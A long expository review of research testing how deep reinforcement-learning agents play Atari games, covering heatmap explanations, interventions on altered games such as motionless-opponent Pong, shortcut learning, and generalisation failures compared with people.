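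The long-term motive is more doubtful. An extra ball scores nothing when the player earns it and helps only after the current ball is lost, by which time discounting has removed most of its value. If the current ball stays in play for another 30 seconds, the extra ball comes into use 450 decisions later, and at γ = 0.99 its points count for 0.99⁴⁵⁰, or about 1 per cent, of their value. The same applies to the bonus, so a DQN with this discount gains little by planning for either unless the ball is likely to be lost soon. The order could instead arise because the right-hand target is easier to reach at the start, and the flash and changed icons then act as a learned cue to move the ball across.

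### Whether nudging counts as cheating

Lapuschkin and colleagues consider whether the agent is cheating and answer that it stays within the rules but exploits weak points in the game, which isn't how people expect someone to play. Human players often share an unwritten agreement about fair play and may lose friends by breaking it. A learning program faces no such penalty unless someone builds one into its reward. They conclude that, for the agent, tunnelling and nudging are both clever ways to collect more points.

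Lapuschkin and colleagues are more critical in the main text, where they write that the agent abuses the tilt threshold. They point out that a real pinball machine would tilt after a few strong movements, and they expect that the agent would fail if someone updated the game to prevent excessive nudging.

The agent does not break the rules by nudging. Atari's instructions list nudging among the normal controls, with the tilt as its penalty. They also say that the game requires skilful use of the flippers, so the designers clearly had a different style of play in mind.

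Separately, the researchers doubt that the skill would carry over to a real table. That doubt is reasonable, but it also applies to a person who had mastered only the Atari version. The comparison with their horse classifier is loose, because the classifier could fail at its own task of recognising horses, whereas the pinball agent's task was to score points in this game, and nudging did score points.

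People can't tell from a heatmap whether a strategy is cheating. In both Breakout and Video Pinball, LRP showed relevance gathering on a place where the agent scored heavily. The researchers describe the Breakout result as strategic behaviour and list the pinball result as a game loophole. That distinction depends on what people think each game is for, and many human players also dig tunnels in Breakout.

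### Aiming in Space Invaders and the kill shot in Pong

After watching their Space Invaders agent play, Greydanus and colleagues used heatmaps to check whether it was aiming, as it seemed to be, or just spraying shots at dense clusters of enemies. The actor responded to one particular alien before the agent fired at it, and the critic responded to the same alien as the agent got close to scoring. Half-trained agents didn't show this pattern and responded mainly to the shield in front of their ship.

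Aiming should produce this sequence of an effect on the choice of move followed by an effect on the forecast. However, the researchers identified the sequence by inspecting videos and did not count how often a highlighted alien was the next to be hit. The actor might also respond to an alien because it happens to be in the line of fire. Removing the highlighted alien would help test this, since an agent that was aiming at it should move towards a different target.

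In Pong, the heatmaps showed that as the ball approached for the agent's unreturnable "kill shot", the agent's output depended on little besides its own paddle, and hardly at all on the ball. The researchers took this as a sign that the agent was relying on a precise series of moves, and dropped their first idea that it was luring the opponent out of position. After the shot, the response was centred on the ball.

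Blurring the ball in the latest frame hardly changed the agent's output, but the agent could still have been using the ball's speed and direction, remembered from earlier frames. The preliminary memory test fits this explanation, since the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. However, Greydanus and colleagues warn that any disturbance might have a large effect at that moment.

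Memory could also explain why the paddle stood out. The ball follows a predictable path, so an agent can work out its position from earlier frames. The paddle is less predictable if the agent draws its moves at random from the actor's probabilities, as it does in training. The latest frame would then be the only reliable guide to where the paddle is. An agent that used the ball in every shot could therefore produce this heatmap. Blurring the ball in several consecutive frames would better test whether the agent uses it, because memory could not then fill in the ball's position.

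Blurring the ball after the kill shot still changed the actor's outputs, although, as the researchers note, neither paddle could change the outcome by then. A bright patch on an actor's map can therefore appear even when the agent's choice of move no longer matters.

### Failures in Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and Enduro

The A3C agents never reached the human reference score in three other games, and Greydanus and colleagues used heatmaps to investigate why. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents seemed to follow the corridors. Eating the dots changes how a corridor looks, so the corridors roughly indicated where Ms. Pac-Man was. The agents did not respond to her icon or the ghosts, and they failed to avoid the ghosts.

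In Frostbite, where the player jumps between floating platforms, the agent responded to the goal at the top of the screen but not to the platform it needed to land on. In the racing game Enduro, it responded to the distant mountains but not to the car it should have been avoiding.

The researchers noticed that being caught by a ghost gave a reward of zero, and suggested that this gave the agent too little information. That can't be the whole explanation, because losing the ball in Breakout also takes away no points, and an agent trained by the same method learned to keep the ball in play. In both games, the player loses the chance to score more points later. Ghosts may make that loss harder to learn, since they move in more complicated ways than a ball.

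The Pong and Ms. Pac-Man results also show how much the interpretation of a heatmap can depend on the score. The Pong agent hardly responded to the ball, and the Ms. Pac-Man agents hardly responded to the ghosts. The researchers concluded that the Pong agent had mastered a predictable game, but that the Ms. Pac-Man agents had overlooked the ghosts. Both conclusions may be right, but the heatmaps were dark in both cases, and the quality of play suggested how to read them.

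### A Pong game with two balls

Beylier and colleagues tested whether heatmaps could predict an agent's choices. They built their own version of Pong and trained A2C agents on three forms of it. One had the usual single ball. Another added a second ball that didn't affect the score. In the third, the agent gained a point each time it hit the second ball and lost one each time it missed. In all three, the main ball scored as in normal Pong.

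LRP gave most relevance to the main ball when the second ball was worthless, but relevance shifted to the second ball when hitting it earned points. The researchers took 20 trained agents for each version of the game and ran each agent through 100 trials in which it could reach only one of the two balls. The agents most often went for the ball with more relevance. Swapping the balls' colours made no difference.

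The agents that preferred the second ball had in effect given up on the normal aim of Pong. This made sense under their reward, because the opponent's paddle followed the main ball, while each hit on the second ball immediately earned a point. The agents trained with a worthless second ball also sometimes went for it, which matched the relevance that the heatmaps still showed on it. This habit would not have been visible from their scores alone.

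These trials measured behaviour separately from the heatmaps, a check that the tunnelling and kill-shot claims lack. But the change in reward could have altered both the relevance and the choices, so the agreement between them does not prove that relevance tracks preference in any single agent. To show that, the researchers would need to compare agents trained on the same form of the game and see whether those with more relevance on a ball also chose it more often.

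## Changing the game to test an explanation

An explanation of how an agent plays implies predictions about games it has not yet played. If a Breakout agent aims at tunnels, for example, it should also aim at a tunnel that has been moved. Researchers rarely test such predictions. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited common heatmap methods and found that 11 of them made claims about agents based on heatmaps, 46 in total. Forty of the claims gave an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three had any further experimental support.

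Two of those three were Annasamy and Sycara's tests with the extra pellet in Ms. Pac-Man and the upturned formation in Space Invaders. In the third, researchers concluded from their visualisations that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They then let it play several games and saw that it died mostly of suffocation.

Some of the other claims would be hard to test, because it is unclear what result would prove them wrong. One was that an agent in the racing game Enduro "celebrates in advance" when it is close to its target. Another was that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

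### From a heatmap to a prediction

Atrey and colleagues recommend putting every such claim into the same form:

{objects X} are bright on the heatmap ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

In Breakout, X is the bricks, R is the ability to recognise a partly complete tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to send the ball towards the tunnel. Writing the claim this way separates three ways it can be wrong. The bricks may be bright for some other reason, the agent may recognise tunnels without using them, or it may not send the ball towards them.

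To test a claim, researchers have to change something and see whether the result fits it. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention by what each one changes. The game state is the facts the game's program tracks, such as the position of the ball and which bricks remain.

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept being tested | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise to the picture |
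| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Mirroring the wall of bricks |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Moving the player to a new position |

Most heatmap methods blur or cover pixels, which distorts the picture. A semantics-preserving intervention produces a valid game screen and keeps the relevant concept intact. For example, a tunnel is still a tunnel after it is mirrored. Researchers who study causation call an intervention "fat-hand" if it accidentally changes something else that matters.

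The same intervention can belong to different categories, depending on the claim. Moving a tunnel to the left keeps the tunnel but changes its distance from the paddle, so it is not a clean test of a claim about that distance.

Such changes are difficult in the original Atari software because the game state is buried in the console's memory. Atrey and colleagues therefore used Toybox, a set of Atari games that Foley, Tosch and colleagues rewrote from scratch (*TOYBOX*, 2018). The new versions look almost identical to the originals, though the physics does not match exactly. Researchers can stop a Toybox game at any point, change any part of it and let the agent continue.

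### The moved tunnel

Atrey and colleagues trained an agent to play Breakout with A2C, an actor-critic method. They chose a moment when the heatmap was bright on a tunnel, then shifted the whole wall sideways by different amounts. The heatmap dimmed at the tunnel when the wall moved left and brightened there when it moved right.

The paddle was on the right of the screen, so the agent might have responded more to tunnels near the paddle. To check this, the researchers also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The brightness still did not follow the tunnel as it should have if the explanation were right. Mirroring the bricks alone, and then the bricks, ball and paddle together, gave the same result.

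Mirroring everything is the fairest of these tests, because Breakout's rules are the same on the left and right, so a fully mirrored position is worth as much as the original. A test that puts the tunnel in the middle of the wall is less fair. A tunnel there might be worth less than one at the edge, in which case even an agent that understood tunnels perfectly could respond to it less.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that the heatmap's brightness depended heavily on location. The result refutes the idea that the tunnel itself made the heatmap bright, wherever it was. The tunnel and the bright patch had appeared together in ordinary play because the tunnel was always in much the same place.

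The agent may still have had a strategy despite this result. Suppose an agent always digs on the left, steers the ball there from many angles and paddle positions, and changes its play once the gap is open. This is a strategy because it serves a goal and adapts to the situations that normally arise. A tennis player who always serves to the opponent's backhand has a strategy too, even if it would fail against a left-hander. But the agent can't apply the idea elsewhere, and saying that it "has learned to aim at tunnels" suggests that it can.

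The test also measured the heatmap, not the agent's aim. The brightness could change while the agent still hit the ball towards the gap, or stay the same while the agent missed it. The next experiment by Atrey and colleagues shows that brightness and behaviour do not always change together.

### The displayed score in Amidar

In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player tries to walk through every passage in a network while avoiding enemies. On the heatmaps of an A2C agent, the score display was often as bright as the player's figure, even though the digits have no effect on the game.

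The agent may have learned to associate a rising score with reward, or it may have used the score to look up its next move in a memorised list. The second is possible because Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that repeats the same route reaches the same score at the same place.

Atrey and colleagues tested whether the agent used the score as a guide by changing the display in four ways:

| Manipulation | Number on the display |
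|---|---|
| Periodic reset | Returns to 0 every 5 to 20 steps |
| Random | A new number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps |
| Fixed | One number from 0 to 200 for the whole game |
| Countdown | Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 at every step |

The results are averages over 50 samples of the first 1,000 steps of play. The manipulations reduced the agent's earnings by differing amounts, typically because it died early. Yet the brightness of the score display in the heatmaps followed almost the same course as in unaltered games. The correlation between the change in earnings and the change in brightness was between 0.04 and 0.27 for heatmaps made by masking objects. Even at the highest correlation, one accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation in the other (0.274² = 0.075).

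Changing the digits alone made the agent play worse, so the heatmap correctly showed that they mattered. But it didn't show how they affected the agent's play. When the digits were wrong, someone who looked only at the heatmaps would have thought the agent was playing normally.

The experiment is consistent with a memorised route but doesn't prove it. A countdown from 3,000 shows the agent numbers it may never have seen at that stage of a game, and this alone could disrupt its play. The fixed numbers are a better test, because scores up to 200 should be familiar. A direct test would be to show the agent a score from later in its usual route and check whether it makes the moves that belong there.

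### The distance of enemies in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues had also noticed that enemies seemed brighter on the heatmaps when close to the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoid them. To check this, they recorded the distance and brightness of five enemies over 1,000 frames.

With object masking, the correlations ranged from −0.30 to 0.12, where a negative number means closer enemies were brighter. When the researchers then moved enemies nearer the player or further away, the correlations shrank to between −0.06 and 0.04, so distance had practically no effect on brightness.

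The results from the blur method better illustrate why the intervention was needed. In ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. Someone with only these recordings could reasonably have concluded that distance mattered. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction. Something else that varies with distance during normal play, such as the enemy's position in the maze, probably produced the original pattern.

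As with the tunnel, this is evidence against an explanation of the heatmap, but it doesn't show whether the agent avoided enemies. The researchers could have tested that by putting an enemy in the agent's path and recording whether the agent turned away.

### Three requirements for a Breakout player

Foley and colleagues had already tested behaviour directly in Breakout. They wrote down three things that a player who understands the game should be able to do:

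- remove any single remaining brick quickly
- return the ball whatever its starting angle
- quickly complete and use a tunnel anywhere in the wall

The researchers tested two actor-critic agents, trained with PPO in the Toybox version of the game. One had trained for 10 million steps and averaged 407 points, and the other had trained for 50 million steps and averaged 777 out of a possible 864. In every test the agent had one life, one wall and the equivalent of four minutes of human play. They repeated each test 30 times because the agents choose some of their moves at random.

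To test the first requirement, Foley and colleagues left a single brick on the screen and measured how long the agent took to hit it, then did the same for every other brick. The median time ranged from about 20 to 400 steps, depending on the brick. The agent with more training hit more of the bricks quickly, but it was just as slow with the worst ones. The fast and slow bricks had no obvious pattern, and the left and right sides of the wall did not match. They concluded that the agents were not particularly good at aiming at the last brick.

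The agents did much better with new starting angles. They could return balls launched at angles they might never have seen in training. The exception was a horizontal launch, which no player could return, because Breakout has no gravity and the ball bounces from side to side forever. At the other angles, the agent with more training cleared the wall in at least one of its 30 attempts.

When the ball launched steeply, the agent sometimes got stuck. The ball went straight up and down the middle of the screen, and the agent kept hitting it with the exact centre of the paddle, never missing but making no progress. Foley and colleagues remark that they would not expect people to play like this.

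To test the third requirement, the researchers gave the agents a wall with a tunnel that was complete except for one brick. They varied which brick it was and measured how soon the agent removed it. An agent that had learned what a tunnel was for should have removed the brick quickly anywhere in the wall, but the times ranged from 17 to 400 steps. Wherever the tunnel was, the agent with less training tended to send the ball to the right side of the screen, and the agent with more training tended to send it to the centre column.

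If these two agents tunnelled because they had a general aim of making tunnels, they would have sent the ball to the unfinished gap. They would have done the same if, as Nikulin and colleagues suggested, they habitually struck wherever the ball had already broken through. If they had memorised a series of moves, they would have failed when the ball started at a new angle. The remaining explanation is that they habitually send the ball to one part of the wall and are skilled at returning it from different angles.

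The evidence comes from only two agents, and other training runs might produce different habits or a more general skill. It also provides little information about DQNs, which learn differently. Still, an agent can average 777 points in Breakout without being able to use a tunnel in a new place.

### An agent that watched its opponent

Researchers already had a suspicion to test in Breakout, but in Pong they found the problem by building an agent whose decisions they could read. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) call their agents SCoBots, short for successive concept bottleneck agents. A bottleneck here is a stage that all the information must pass through in a form people can understand.

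1. The first stage lists the objects on the screen, such as "ball" or "player", with properties like position, previous position and size.
2. The second stage calculates relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them, or how fast one is moving.
3. The last stage is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about these numbers that ends in an action. In a skiing game, for example, the agent turned right because its horizontal distance to the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

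Delfosse and colleagues first trained a small neural network with PPO to choose actions from the relations, then trained a decision tree to imitate it. The agents received the objects from the console's memory, so they did not have to find them in the picture. On nine Atari games, SCoBots did about as well as ordinary deep agents trained with PPO for the same 20 million frames. In Pong, SCoBots outscored the opponent by an average of 17.2 points, and the deep agents by 16.4.

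The decision tree for Pong unexpectedly showed that the agent largely ignored the ball and decided where to move by comparing the height of its own paddle with the height of its opponent's.

This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball up and down with a slight delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded the positions of both during 100,000 frames of random play, taking every tenth frame, and found a correlation of 99.6 per cent between their heights. The paddle is therefore an excellent guide to the ball's height, and may even be more convenient than the ball itself, which flickers on the Atari screen. The opponent's position is a shortcut, a cue that is associated with success in training but is not what the task is about.

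To test whether ordinary deep agents also relied on the opponent's paddle, the researchers made it invisible, though it still moved and returned the ball. Both the SCoBots and the deep PPO agents fell to the level of random play, and DQNs had similar drops. Yet heatmaps of the deep PPO agents and DQNs had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that these agents were playing for the right reasons.

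The heatmaps may still have been right. An agent might use the ball to judge when to act and the opponent to judge where to go, in which case both would matter. A heatmap can show that the opponent's paddle influences a move, but not that the agent is using it as a substitute for the ball. Some agents may not use this shortcut. The heatmaps that Greydanus and colleagues made of an A3C agent highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle before its best shot.

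Delfosse and colleagues repaired the SCoBot by deleting the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it. The new agent averaged 17.5 points in normal Pong, so it didn't need to see the opponent to win. It also played well when the opponent was invisible, but that was guaranteed because its input never included the opponent.

A second remedy was to give a SCoBot an extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball. Agents trained this way no longer relied on the opponent. A random player needs about 2,200 steps on average to win its first point in Pong, so the ordinary reward gives a beginner little guidance about what to watch.

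### Whether the missing opponent was just an unfamiliar picture

One objection to the test with the invisible opponent is that the deep agents had never seen a Pong screen with one paddle. A network can produce nonsense for an unfamiliar picture even if it never used the missing part to find the ball. The same objection applies to SCoBots. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) explains that the software fills in zeros for a missing object, so the decision tree receives numbers that may make no sense.

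A second altered version of Pong largely avoids this problem. The opponent remains visible but, after returning the ball, stands still until the agent hits the ball back. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) describe in *HackAtari* how they produced this version by changing the console's memory while the game runs. The memory holds the opponent's position in two places. The game immediately overwrites any change to one, but changing the other keeps the paddle where it is.

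Every object now looks normal, and the opponent stands somewhere it could stand in an ordinary game. The game is also no harder, since the opponent's paddle poses no threat while the ball is on its way to the agent. The scores are averages of the agent's points minus the opponent's:

| Player | Normal Pong | Motionless opponent |
|---|---|---|
| PPO agent trained on normal Pong | 16.0 | −12.6 |
| PPO agent trained with the motionless opponent | Not reported | 18.1 |
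| People | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Random play | About −20.7 | −20.1 |

The first agent went from winning easily to losing heavily, while an agent trained on the altered game mastered it. The people were poor players, but their scores hardly changed. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) make the general argument for such tests in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Difficulty may explain why an agent fails on a harder game, but it cannot explain failure on a game that is as easy as before or easier.

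The agent still did better than random play. With a score of −12.6, it won about eight points for every 21 it lost, which is roughly what one would expect from an agent that follows the opponent. The opponent stops at the height where it hit the ball, and a ball that then flies fairly flat arrives near that height. An agent that lines up with the motionless paddle would return the flat shots and miss the steep ones.

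The test with a motionless opponent is still somewhat unfamiliar to the network, because in normal play the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost never at very different heights. Researchers have to separate two cues to find out which one an agent uses, and if the cues always went together in training, any screen that separates them will be new. But the motionless opponent does rule out the simpler explanation that a missing object confused the network.

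It does not show that the deep agent ignored the ball. Suppose the ball arrives at a height of 100 pixels and the opponent has stopped at 60. An agent that uses only the ball moves to 100, one that uses only the opponent moves to 60, and one that gives them equal weight moves to 80. The paddle is 16 pixels high, so it reaches only 8 pixels above and below its centre, and the last two agents both miss and get the same score. Recording where the deep agent's paddle goes for many combinations of heights would show how much weight it gives to each cue.

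*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Neuwirth and Riley, 2021) describes an earlier experiment that also supports the shortcut explanation. Neuwirth and Riley built their own version of Pong and trained agents with a simple policy-gradient method, which learns action probabilities directly from the results of games, without Q-values or a critic. The agents learned to beat an opponent that always followed the ball. Neuwirth and Riley then changed the opponent to move up and down at random whenever the ball was travelling away from it. The opponent was still visible and moving, but the agents now did no better than random play. They also failed against people.

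Neuwirth and Riley suspected that the agents used the paddle as a cue because the ball was hard to see. When they increased the ball's diameter from 2 pixels to 6, an agent trained in the new game did better than all their other agents and could compete with a human opponent. This result makes sense if an agent learns to use whichever cue is easiest to pick up. However, their networks were small and received only the differences between frames, so the size of the ball may matter less for a DQN.

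An agent can also depend on its opponent by exploiting a weakness, which is a reasonable strategy that people use too, not a shortcut. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) describes a DQN that learned to aim at the top or bottom of the screen because the built-in opponent couldn't return those shots. This strategy fails when the opponent improves, whereas using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball can fail even when the opponent gets worse. Training against a changed opponent gave the DQN more general skills.

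### The kangaroo that punches monkeys

Delfosse and colleagues also found an unexpected behaviour in Kangaroo. The player controls a mother kangaroo who has to climb from the bottom floor to the top, where monkeys are holding her joey captive. The monkeys throw coconuts at her, and she earns points for punching them. The agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys instead of rescuing the joey.

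They count this as misalignment, as they do the Pong shortcut, but the two cases are quite different. The Pong agent pursued the game's intended goal but relied on the wrong cue. The Kangaroo agent may have understood its situation perfectly well, since it was trained to score points and punching scores them. Its behaviour departs from the story in the game's manual, but as with nudging in Video Pinball, that is a problem only if people wanted the agent to follow the designers' intentions.

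Punching may not have been the best way to score. According to *HackAtari*, fighting the monkeys brought 4.5 times as many points as pursuing the goal in the manual. But when Delfosse and colleagues gave a SCoBot an additional reward for moving towards the joey, it completed the level and averaged 4,050 points, against 2,777 for a SCoBot without that reward. The second agent had apparently learned a steady way to score and missed a better one. Trial and error can easily lead to this, because the first monkey is close by and the joey is several floors up.

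In *HackAtari*, a PPO agent that had averaged 1,838 points in the normal game scored nothing without the monkeys and coconuts, although it could have climbed to the joey in complete safety. That score alone doesn't show that the agent had learned to pursue only monkeys, because a PPO agent trained from the beginning without monkeys also scored nothing. This second agent probably never reached the joey by chance, and so never learned that climbing to it earned points.

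When the researchers also let the kangaroo start on a randomly chosen floor, the agents learned to reach the joey. The failure in the safe game therefore shows a lack of experience rather than a preference. Comparing the original agent with one trained on the altered game is as important as altering the game. In Pong, the original agent's failure on the altered version is informative because an agent trained on that version succeeded.

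### Copying an agent into a decision tree

Most agents are not built in readable stages. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain through a Surrogate Model* (Sieusahai and Guzdial, 2021) tries to explain existing agents with a surrogate, here a decision tree trained to predict an agent's moves. The study used Rainbow agents, which are value-based, on 13 games.

Sieusahai and Guzdial's program treats the most common colour on the screen as the background and groups touching pixels of the same colour into objects. It records each object's position and velocity, and the tree learns which action the agent takes for each set of these numbers. They trained the trees on 25 games of each kind, which began with 0 to 24 idle moves, and tested them on five more, which began with 25 to 29.

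On the new games, the tree predicted 98 per cent of the agent's moves in Breakout and 90 per cent in Pong, but only 58 per cent in Boxing, where the boxers' moving arms keep changing the shapes that the program has to recognise. A few extra idle moves at the start don't make a game very different, so the tree's accuracy comes partly from having been fitted to similar situations. With sticky actions, which make the games more varied, accuracy in Seaquest fell from 99 to 73 per cent.

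A tree can also predict moves well without capturing the reason for them. In Breakout, the first three levels of the tree mainly used the paddle's position and velocity. If the paddle was already moving left, the tree tended to predict another move to the left. This is often correct, because a paddle with some distance to cover has to keep going. But it doesn't explain why the agent started to move left, which is the decision that determines where the ball goes.

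A surrogate can predict an agent's moves correctly for the wrong reasons, so Sieusahai and Guzdial tested theirs with altered screens. They identified the objects that most influenced the surrogate's predictions, using a method that divides credit for a prediction among the inputs. They then replaced those objects' positions and velocities with values from other situations, choosing the replacements that most changed the surrogate's prediction. If the agent relied on the same objects, its move should change too. For this test they used a surrogate made of 100 trees and tried 200 situations.

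The Rainbow agents changed their moves 72 per cent of the time on average, with rates of 93 per cent in both Breakout and Pong but only 41 per cent in Asterix. These results are better evidence than the accuracy of the predictions, because the researchers chose the alterations independently of the agent.

Even so, a changed move is only weak evidence that the surrogate and the agent agree, because the agent might have switched to a move the surrogate didn't predict. In Breakout, the Q-values of the available actions are nearly equal whenever the ball is far from the paddle, so any small disturbance could change the agent's choice. Changing less important objects by a similar amount would have provided a comparison. If the agent's move changed nearly as often, the 93 per cent figure would be little reason to think the surrogate had found the right objects.

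Converting a network into readable rules can also change how it plays. Grandien and colleagues built SCoBots that learn to find objects in the picture, then converted their PPO-trained networks into sets of if-then rules. Two of the networks each averaged 16.8 points in Pong. The rules extracted from one, which used a shortened list of inputs, averaged 14.4. The rules from the other averaged −7.6, so someone reading them to understand the network would have been studying a much worse player.

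The Pong researchers avoided this difficulty because they did not rely on the tree to explain the deep agents. The tree gave them the idea that an agent might be following the opponent, and they tested that idea on the deep agents by changing the game. Researchers could do the same with a surrogate of a Breakout agent. If the surrogate's tree checked for a gap in the bricks, they could fill the gap and see whether the Breakout agent sent the ball somewhere else.

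## Trained agents and people on altered versions of the games

Researchers can test an explanation of one agent's play by changing one game. To find out whether trained agents generally cope with change as well as people do, they need to alter many games and have people play them too. The early studies compared agents only with other programs and assumed that people would cope with the changes.

### Breakout with new layouts

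A player that knows a game's rules can cope with a new layout by using them to work out what to do. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, built a program that plays Breakout this way. They compared it with A3C, an actor-critic agent that learns which actions to take but doesn't learn explicit rules.

Their program learns small cause-and-effect rules, called schemas, from recorded play. Each schema lists conditions and predicts what happens at the next step if they all hold. For example, a schema might predict that a ball touching a brick earns a point. The program keeps a schema only if it makes no false predictions on the recorded data. To choose its moves, it finds the soonest reward that seems reachable and works backwards to a series of actions that would produce it. If no such series exists, it tries the next reward.

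After training on ordinary layouts, the programs played four new versions of Breakout without any further training, which researchers call a zero-shot test. These are the average scores per game:

| New version | A3C, screen only | A3C, screen and object labels | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Extra wall in the middle | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
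| Group of bricks that moves when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

Schema Networks averaged 36.33 on the standard layout, so raising the paddle did not lower their score. The physics was the same in every version, and a program that plans from the rules only has to make a new plan when the layout changes.

The A3C agents were a weak comparison, though, because they had trained for 200,000 frames, while Greydanus and colleagues trained theirs for 40 million. Kansky and colleagues also give no A3C score for the standard game, so we can't tell how much the agents' scores fell when the layout changed. Schema Networks were also given the objects in the picture and didn't have to find them. Giving A3C similar information helped in two of the four versions.

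A fifth version tested aiming more directly. Both programs first trained, until they stopped improving, on a game in which bricks of six colours earned a point and bricks of two colours lost one. The bad bricks appeared in random places during training, but in the test all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other. Schema Networks averaged 5.77 points, while A3C averaged −3.80 from the screen alone and 1.55 with object labels. The A3C agents showed no preference for the good side. Scores varied a lot from game to game, but the result agrees with Foley and colleagues' later finding that PPO agents were good at returning the ball and poor at choosing where to send it.

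### The consoles' own game modes

Many Atari games came with several modes and difficulty settings. Neither the games nor these settings were designed for research. Machado and colleagues made the settings available in the research software, which includes 414 versions of 48 games.

In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQNs for 50 million frames on the normal versions of four games and then tested them in other modes. They also trained new DQNs on each of those modes for comparison. The last column shows the average score from repeating the best single action throughout the game.

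| Game and mode | DQN trained on the normal game | DQN trained on this mode | One action repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars that change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Freeway, more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43.4 | 67.6 | 1.8 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 258.9 | 753.6 | 192.6 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82.1 | 1,425.2 | 75.8 |

In Freeway the player moves a chicken up and down to cross a road full of cars. A DQN trained on the normal game scored 0.2 in the faster traffic, much less than a player scores by repeating one action, presumably "up". But a DQN trained on the faster traffic didn't beat the repeated action either, so that mode is hard for a DQN to learn. The mode in which cars change speed is a better test of transfer, because a DQN trained on it scored 29.9, while the DQN trained on the normal game scored about half that.

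Space Invaders provides the strongest evidence of poor transfer. A DQN trained on the normal game lost nearly two thirds of its score when the shields moved. Moving shields did not make the game harder, since a DQN trained with them scored 753.6, slightly more than the 698.8 scored by one trained and tested on the normal game.

In Breakout, the DQN kept 60 per cent of its normal score of 72.5 even though it couldn't see the bricks until the ball hit them. It must have earned most of its points by simply returning the ball, since it couldn't aim at gaps in a wall it couldn't see. By contrast, the value-based agents that Beylier and colleagues tested lost nearly all their points when the bricks changed colour. Invisible bricks may be less disruptive because they look like cleared ones, which the network knows from ordinary play, whereas it has never seen bricks in a new colour.

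Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway DQNs every 500,000 frames during training. The DQNs' scores in the faster traffic first rose and then fell while the networks were still learning the normal game. In this pattern, called overfitting, a network becomes more specialised in its training data and worse at anything else.

Two standard remedies helped a little. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely on just a few of them, and ℓ2 regularisation penalises large weights. With both, the score rose from 0.2 to 5.8 in faster traffic and from 15.8 to 20.6 with changing speeds, but it fell from 43.4 to 31.0 in Breakout with hidden bricks.

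### Making the games easier

Most of these modes are harder than the normal game. Blüml and colleagues chose variants that were easier than the original or about as hard, to rule out difficulty as an explanation. Their 2025 preprint covers one variant for each of 15 games, and their poster divides these into strict simplifications and changes that don't affect difficulty.

They made the variants with *HackAtari*, the same memory-editing method that produced the motionless Pong opponent. To stop a car, for example, it can write the car's old position back into memory at every step. The original game program then draws the screen from the altered memory, so the picture always matches what is happening. The method can change only what is stored in that memory, so in Kangaroo it can remove the monkeys but not move the ladders.

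In the Freeway variant, the cars stop. In Frostbite, the player normally jumps between rows of drifting ice to collect 15 blocks for an igloo, then enters it. The altered game keeps the ice still, which makes the jumps easier to time but doesn't change the overall plan.

Blüml and colleagues tested six agents that learn from the screen. Four were value-based: DQN, C51 and two later refinements of DQN called M-DQN and i-DQN. The other two, PPO and IMPALA, were actor-critic agents. IMPALA collects experience from many copies of a game at once.

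They also tested four agents that receive information about objects instead of the ordinary picture. The first receives a black picture with white boxes marking where the objects are, and the second receives a separate picture of this kind for each type of object. The third is a neural network that receives a list of object properties, and the fourth is the SCoBot, whose decisions people can read.

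### What happened to the scores

To compare games with different scoring, the researchers used this formula for the change in performance:

PC = [(S_mod − R_mod) − (S_org − R_org)] / |S_org − R_org|

S is the player's score and R is the score of random play, each measured in both the original and the modified game. PC is 0 if the player's lead over random play stays the same in the modified game, and −1 if the lead disappears.

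In Pong with the motionless opponent, the PPO agent's lead over random play shrank from 36.7 points to 7.5, so PC is (7.5 − 36.7)/36.7, or −0.80. People's lead grew from 7.0 points to 7.9, which gives a PC of +0.13.

The agent did much worse than people by this measure, but their scores in the altered game were almost equal, at −12.6 and −12.2. The agent's score fell much further because it was much better at the normal game. PC measures how well a player copes with the change rather than who plays the altered game better.

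The formula also produces huge percentages for anyone who barely beats random play in the original game. The largest change marked on the poster is 7,064 per cent, which a player would get if their lead over random play grew from 1 point to about 72.

IMPALA coped best among the agents that learn from the screen, but still lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. These are the average falls in human-normalised score for all ten agents:

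| Agent | What it receives | Average fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| M-DQN | Screen | 140 |
| C51 | Screen | 140 |
| DQN | Screen | 130 |
| PPO | Screen | 120 |
| i-DQN | Screen | 100 |
| IMPALA | Screen | 50 |
| White boxes | Objects | 70 |
| Separate boxes for each type | Objects | 60 |
| Network with object list | Objects | 60 |
| SCoBots | Objects | 20 |

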